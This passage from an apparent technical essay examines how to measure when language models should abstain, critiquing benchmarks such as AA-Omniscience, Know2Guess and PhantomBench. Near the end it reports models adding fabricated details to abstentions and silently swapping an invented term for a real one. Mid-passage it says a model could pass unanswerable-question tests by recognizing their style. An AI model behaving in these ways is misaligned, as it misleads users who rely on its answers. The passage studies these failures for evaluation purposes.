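In another test, You and colleagues had an external program use the formula to choose between each model's answer and a larger model's. This gained 0.18 to 0.27 points per question over the models' own choices. A program that used only each model's average accuracy, and ignored its confidence in the particular question, did at least as well, so the whole gain came from weighing the costs correctly.

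## Measuring a boundary that has no sharp edge

To test whether a model follows a rule such as answering only when it is more than 75% sure, a researcher needs questions the model is partly sure of. The easiest test of whether a model knows its limits has none, because it mixes questions the model surely knows with questions nobody could answer. Suppose a researcher writes 50 questions about capital cities and 50 about people who don't exist. A model that answers whenever it is more than 10% sure and one that answers only when it is more than 90% sure would both answer the first 50, decline the rest, and get a perfect score.

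A sound measurement needs questions of every difficulty. It should report:

- the distribution of recall rates, from repeated samples of each question
- coverage and the share of wrong answers at several thresholds
- how often the model abstains on questions it nearly always gets right
- policy refusals and unreadable replies, counted separately from abstentions
- the prompt, the temperature, the number of samples and the grader

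It should also include Moon's checks on whether the model will decline at all, responds to a stated threshold and has informative confidence.

### Fitting a curve

A fitted curve can describe how gradually knowledge fades across topics. The researcher orders facts by a proxy for how often the training text mentions them, such as Wikipedia page views, and picks questions spread evenly over the logarithm of that number. The model answers each question several times at temperature 1. The researcher then fits the recall rates with the same kind of logistic curve that Li used for model size:

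g(x) = c / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀ x − m)))

Here x is the number of page views, m is the midpoint on the logarithmic scale, k is the slope and c is the ceiling. For multiple-choice questions, the curve also needs a floor, because guesses among four options are right 25% of the time.

Suppose the midpoint is 3 (1,000 views), the slope is 2 per factor of ten, and the ceiling is 100%. Each factor of ten in page views then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e², or about 7.4. The recall rate is 12% at 100 views, 50% at 1,000 and 88% at 10,000. The distance between the points where the curve reaches 10% and 90% of its ceiling is

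width = 2 ln 9 / k = 4.39 / 2 ≈ 2.2 factors of ten

so the boundary stretches from about 80 views to about 12,500.

The ceiling matters as much as the slope for an abstention rule. The average recall rate passes 75% at about 3,500 views if the ceiling is 100%, and at about 6,400 views if the ceiling is 90%. If the ceiling is 70%, the rate never reaches 75%. Founding years may well have a low ceiling, since Li's models averaged only 47% on them even for subjects with wide Wikipedia coverage.

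The curve's width probably overstates how gradual the boundary is, because page views are a noisy proxy for the number of mentions. Even a perfectly sharp threshold would give a curve 2.2 orders of magnitude wide if page views predicted the number of mentions only to within a factor of about seven. The curve also can't show whether individual facts are half-known, so the researcher needs the variance test on the repeated answers as well.

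Error bars on the slope are easy to underestimate. Suppose each fact is either fully known or fully unknown, the true slope is 2, and the ceiling is known to be 100%. With 200 questions, the 95% interval for the slope would typically be about 1.5 to 2.5, which corresponds to a width of 1.8 to 2.9 factors of ten. Asking each question eight times doesn't narrow this interval, because the model would get a given question right every time or wrong every time. A researcher who treated the 1,600 replies as independent would report an interval almost three times too narrow.

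### Risk against coverage

The popularity curve describes what a model knows, while a *risk–coverage curve* describes how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. To draw the curve, a researcher ranks the answers by confidence, releases only the most confident ones, and records the *risk*, which is the share of released answers that are wrong. The researcher repeats this at every level of *coverage*, which is the share of all answers that are released.

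The table shows the risk for the three invented models whose scores under a 75% rule were 55, 12.5 and 0.

| Coverage | Sharp, accurate confidence | Graded, accurate confidence | Sharp, 60% confidence on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2% | 13% | 40% |
| 50% | 2% | 25% | 40% |
| 75% | 21% | 38% | 40% |
| 100% | 40% | 50% | 40% |

The sharp model with accurate confidence keeps its risk at 2% until it has answered the 60 questions it knows, and then the risk climbs quickly. The graded model's risk rises in a straight line. The model with the same confidence in everything has constant risk, because answering fewer questions removes right and wrong answers in equal proportion.

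A straight line doesn't prove that facts are half-known, though. A model could know 50 facts perfectly and the other 50 not at all, but have calibrated confidence spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Its curve would be identical to the graded model's, because the curve depends only on how often answers at each confidence level are right, not on whether the model would answer the same question correctly again.

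Coverage and risk together determine the score at any threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the graded model scores 12.5 points per 100 questions if it answers a quarter of them and 0 if it answers half. At a threshold of 50%, it scores 19 points if it answers a quarter and 25 if it answers half. The best level of coverage depends on the user's threshold, and users can find it from a curve of risk against coverage.

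A model that decides for itself when to abstain gives only one point on this plot for each prompt. To get more points, the researcher has to ask all the questions again with a different stated threshold. If the points bunch together, the stated threshold has little effect on when the model abstains. The researcher can instead score one set of replies with several penalties. This takes less computation and shows which users the model's usual level of caution suits, but it doesn't test whether the model can adjust that level.

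### One score fixes one threshold

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) present the best-known current index, which they designed for the testing company Artificial Analysis. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and an abstention or a partly correct answer scores 0. The index is the average score multiplied by 100. The error penalty is L = 1, so the best threshold for answering is 50% confidence.

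The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Most people would take "confident" to mean a bar higher than 50%. A model that follows the instruction by declining when it is 60% sure gives up an average of 0.2 points each time.

When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. The current version, AA-Omniscience v1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics. According to Artificial Analysis, it leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower and the scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones. Claude Fable 5.2 nonetheless leads with 67.

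A score of 67 with an accuracy of 79% implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong. Anyone who knows the number of wrong answers can rescore the replies with other penalties. The table shows the rescored results for three Claude models at their highest reasoning effort. The figures for Fable 5 and 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested both models on the older questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
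|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, older questions | 65.4% | 22.0% | 65 | 43 | −1 | −133 |
| Fable 5.1, older questions | 67.2% | 23.8% | 67 | 43 | −4 | −147 |
| Fable 5.2, v1.1 questions | 79% | 12% | 79 | 67 | 43 | −29 |

Fable 5 and 5.1 tie on the index. Fable 5.1 is better for someone who doesn't mind wrong answers, and Fable 5 is better under a 75% or 90% rule. Under either rule, though, both would do worse than a model that declined every question. Fable 5.2 is clearly useful under a 75% rule but loses points under a 90% rule, at least if it abstains only as often as it did under this prompt.

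The ranking of models from different companies could change too. Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it doesn't get right. To beat Fable 5.2, it would need an accuracy above about 5% if the penalty were 9, and above about 49% if the penalty were 3.

Reporting accuracy and hallucination rate separately avoids committing to one threshold, but combining them again can lower a model's score when the model improves. Artificial Analysis counts AA-Omniscience accuracy as 10% of its general Intelligence Index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate as another 5%. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.2 has about 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 other responses. If it replaced one abstention with a right answer, its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 12/21 to 12/20, because that rate is calculated only over the questions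 it didn't get right. Its contribution to the index would fall from 10.04 points to 10.00, even though the model had become more useful.

### What single answers leave out

These results show large changes in how readily models answer. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was 4 points more accurate. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 was 7 points more accurate than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate had risen 14 points to 50%.

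None of this shows how gradual the models' knowledge is, because each model answers each question only once. Astra evidently declines many more of the questions it would get wrong, but its knowledge of some of them may be partial.

A check on the index's stability gives the best hint about gradation. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times on the original 6,000 questions and found a standard deviation below 0.005. This must be on a scale from −1 to 1, since a single question moves the 100-point index by more than 0.005. If a model answered every question and had a 50% recall rate on each, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.013. With a standard deviation below 0.005, at most about 15% of questions can be coin flips between a right and a wrong answer.

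That would fit Feng and colleagues' claim that recall rates cluster at 0 and 1, but it is weak evidence. Artificial Analysis now runs models without reasoning at temperature 0, and if it did so here, their answers would barely vary from one reply to the next, whatever they knew. Switching between answering and abstaining also moves the score less, so a model could be doing that on as many as 60% of questions. Publishing the ten replies to each question would settle the matter without any new runs.

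### Know2Guess and its four zones

A benchmark with several levels of difficulty might seem to cover the middle. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know2Guess*, wrote 1,200 questions in four zones:

- Zone A has 420 questions from public tests, on relatively well-known matters.
- Zone B has 300 from the same tests, on less well-known ones.
- Zone C has 240 public questions with an added difficulty, such as a note that a plausible but wrong answer is "jar".
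- Zone D has 240 questions that have no supported answer.

Some Zone D questions ask about invented things, such as who painted the mural "Northern Survey" for the Alderport civic hall. Others ask about an undocumented relation between plausible elements. Still others leave out information needed for an answer, for example by asking which of two identical folders has moved.

Nine open models, with 0.25 to 24 billion parameters, responded to 1,080 of the questions at temperature 0 and had to label each reply as an answer, an abstention or a policy refusal. The main score, "reliability", is the share of questions on which the model answered correctly in zones A to C or abstained in Zone D. "Boundary sharpness" is reliability in Zone D minus reliability in Zone C. The table shows five of the models and two imaginary ones. The last column is in points per 100 questions, calculated from the published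 counts.

| Model | Right, A–C | Abstained, A–C | Abstained, D | Reliability | "Boundary sharpness" | Score, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 6% | 92% | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44% | 4% | 94% | 0.54 | 0.47 | −8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34% | 36% | 100% | 0.47 | 0.82 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28% | 33% | 81% | 0.38 | 0.66 | −13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 0% | 11% | 0.35 | −0.29 | −31 |
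| Always abstains | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Always correct | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 80 |

"Boundary sharpness" is a poor name for this metric. Sharpness suggests a slope, which can only be measured if the questions are ordered along some scale, but the metric is a difference between two fixed groups. It also rewards the wrong behavior, since a model that always abstains gets the maximum of 1 and a perfect model gets 0. Qwen3-8B has the highest value of the nine models because it abstains perfectly in Zone D but answers only 18% of Zone C questions correctly.

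Meng and colleagues rightly warn against judging a model by unanswerable questions alone, using the example of Qwen3-8B, which also abstained on 36% of the answerable ones. They call these abstentions unnecessary, but many probably weren't, because the questions in zones A to C have answers that this model may not know.

A rough check is possible for Qwen2.5-3B, which was also tested with a prompt that required an answer every time. With that prompt it got about 279 of the answerable questions right, compared with 240 when it could abstain. It had abstained on 285 of these questions, so abstaining apparently lost only about 39 correct answers. Most of its "unnecessary" abstentions were on questions it would have got wrong.

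Reliability also scores both wrong answers and abstentions as zero in Zones A to C, so it rewards guessing on those questions. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, Qwen3-8B moves from third place to first. Meng and colleagues varied the weight on abstaining in Zone D, and Qwen3.5-9B stayed ahead, but that weight doesn't change the score for a wrong answer to an answerable question.

Style alone may be enough to separate the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words and letter patterns of 120 separate questions, with no access to facts. It ranked the Zone D questions above the others with an AUROC of 0.98. Words such as "observatory", "composer" and "festival" pointed to an unanswerable question. A model could therefore do well in Zone D by recognizing how these questions sound. The researchers acknowledge this and treat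 the result as a warning about their benchmark.

### Invented names and rare ones

Invented names are convenient for testing because any fact the model gives about them is wrong, so graders don't need to know the right answer. It is harder to tell whether a model's behavior on invented names predicts how it handles obscure real ones, which is what matters to users.

For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made 62,411 concepts, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only those that never appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, then asked models whether each concept exists, what it means, and when and where it originated.

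The wording of the question strongly affected how often models abstained. Six open models failed to abstain in 16% of replies when asked whether a concept existed, and in 33% when asked what it meant. Gemini 3.6 Flash failed on 6% of invented terms with the existence question and 42% with the meaning question. The models can often detect that a name is unfamiliar, but they are less likely to abstain when the user seems sure that the thing is real.

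Jung and Gonen also collected real concepts that were either rare (at most 15 appearances in the same documents) or common (at least 500). They measured abstention in 64 settings, combining eight models, four question types, and two kinds of concept (terms and names). Abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with those on rare concepts and at 0.31 with those on common ones. The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting a different spelling.

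Abstention rates on invented names seem to predict how cautious a model is about rare ones in general, but not which rare facts it knows, because each of the 64 points is an average over many concepts. A high correlation doesn't even require similar rates. If one model declined 90% of invented names and 50% of rare ones, and another declined 50% and 10%, the two would fit a straight line perfectly. The abstention rates also don't show whether declining a rare concept was right. Abstaining on an invented name is correct at every threshold above zero, but whether it is correct on a real one depends on the recall rate, which Jung and Gonen didn't measure.

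AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, covers more reasons why a question may be unanswerable. According to Jung and Gonen, it found that fine-tuning models for reasoning makes them worse at abstaining. Their own results mostly agree, since the reasoning models they tested failed more often than most of the others. But GPT-OSS 20B failed less often at medium reasoning effort than at low effort, so longer reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause. AbstentionBench's breadth makes it useful for finding the kinds of question a model mishandles. PhantomBench is the better guide to rare knowledge because it includes a comparison with real concepts. Neither replaces a set of real questions about rare facts, with known answers and repeated samples.

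### Prompts and graders

Changing the prompt can alter a model's measured boundary more than changing the model. On Know2Guess, Llama 3 8B abstained on 11% of the unanswerable questions with the standard prompt and 73% with a shorter version, while the share of answerable questions it got right fell only from 41% to 37%. Its reliability score ranged from 0.28 to 0.44 across four prompts, a larger gap than the 0.10 between Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-8B. Researchers should therefore report the range of results over several prompts.

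Graders add errors of their own. Giordano and Razniewski used a model to grade their open-ended test, compared its grades with people's on 200 statements, and found 80% agreement. Jung and Gonen's grader had the simpler task of deciding whether a reply was an abstention, and it agreed with four human annotators as well as they agreed with each other.

Random grading errors make sharp knowledge look graded. Suppose a grader marks 5% of right answers wrong, independently each time. A model that knows a fact perfectly will then get eight marks out of eight only 66% of the time, so about a third of its firmly known facts will appear to be in the middle zone. An error that repeats every time leaves the boundary looking just as sharp but puts it in the wrong place. For example, if the answer key lacks a valid spelling that the model always uses, the measured recall rate falls from 1 to 0.

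Grading errors also matter more at strict thresholds. Marking one right answer wrong lowers a model's score by 2 points when L = 1 and by 10 points when L = 9, so a test at a 90% threshold needs a much more accurate grader than one at 50%.

### What counts as abstaining

Researchers also have to decide which replies count as abstentions. On Know2Guess, Qwen2.5-1.5B labelled 67% of its replies to harmless questions as policy refusals. Counting these as abstentions would have credited the model with caution when it was misusing the label. Meng and colleagues treat replies with no label as attempted answers, so that a model can't earn credit by ignoring the format. Reading the replies more leniently changed the score of only one model in nine.

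Partly correct answers are another difficult case. One AA-Omniscience question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" would be good enough for many purposes, but it is graded partly correct and scores 0, the same as "I don't know". A model that often rounds its answers could therefore have a low hallucination rate without abstaining much.

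A reply can also abstain and make something up at the same time. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found false claims in 17% of them. Asked about a nonexistent "Delta Air train crash", one model correctly replied that it knew of no such event, then described a plausible incident in Atlanta that the researchers marked as false. A model may also replace an invented term with a similar real one and explain that instead, without saying so. Jung and Gonen leave this case out of their framework, but a user who doesn't notice the switch may be worse off than one who gets no answer.

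### Contamination

If a model has trained on the test questions, its recall rates on them will be too high, and facts it would otherwise half-know may look firmly known. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private and compares scores on the public and private ones. Across 86 models, the two differed by 0.2 points on average. But this was at the launch of v1.1, when the public questions were new, so it mainly shows that the two sets are equally hard. If public scores later rose above private ones, that would suggest models had trained on the public questions.

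Detecting contamination afterwards is much harder. Meng and colleagues labelled their public questions by the risk that models had seen them, then compared high-risk and low-risk questions of the same kind. They could closely match only ten questions in each group. With looser matching, Mistral's apparent advantage on high-risk questions was 9 points or 42 points, depending on which features they matched, so we can't conclude much from the comparison.

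Questions about invented things can also go out of date. Giordano and Razniewski's list of 100 things that don't exist includes the "iPhone 19 Pro", which may soon exist. Jung and Gonen used web searches to flag 4.6% of the concepts they checked as real, though removing these didn't change their findings. Their method has an advantage over a fixed list because it can generate new names whenever the old ones have leaked into training data.

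### How to spend the samples

The number of samples needed per question depends on what the researcher wants to know. Measuring one question's recall rate to within five percentage points takes up to about 400 replies. That may be worthwhile for a few dozen questions near an important threshold, but it is far too many replies per question for a whole benchmark.

The popularity curve and the variance test work better with many questions asked a few times each. Suppose we can collect 1,600 replies. With 200 questions asked eight times each, the slope in the earlier example has a margin of error of about 0.5 if the facts are sharp. With 800 questions asked twice each, the margin is about 0.26, and two attempts are enough for the variance test. Asking 1,600 questions once each would narrow the margin to about 0.18 but rule out the variance test.
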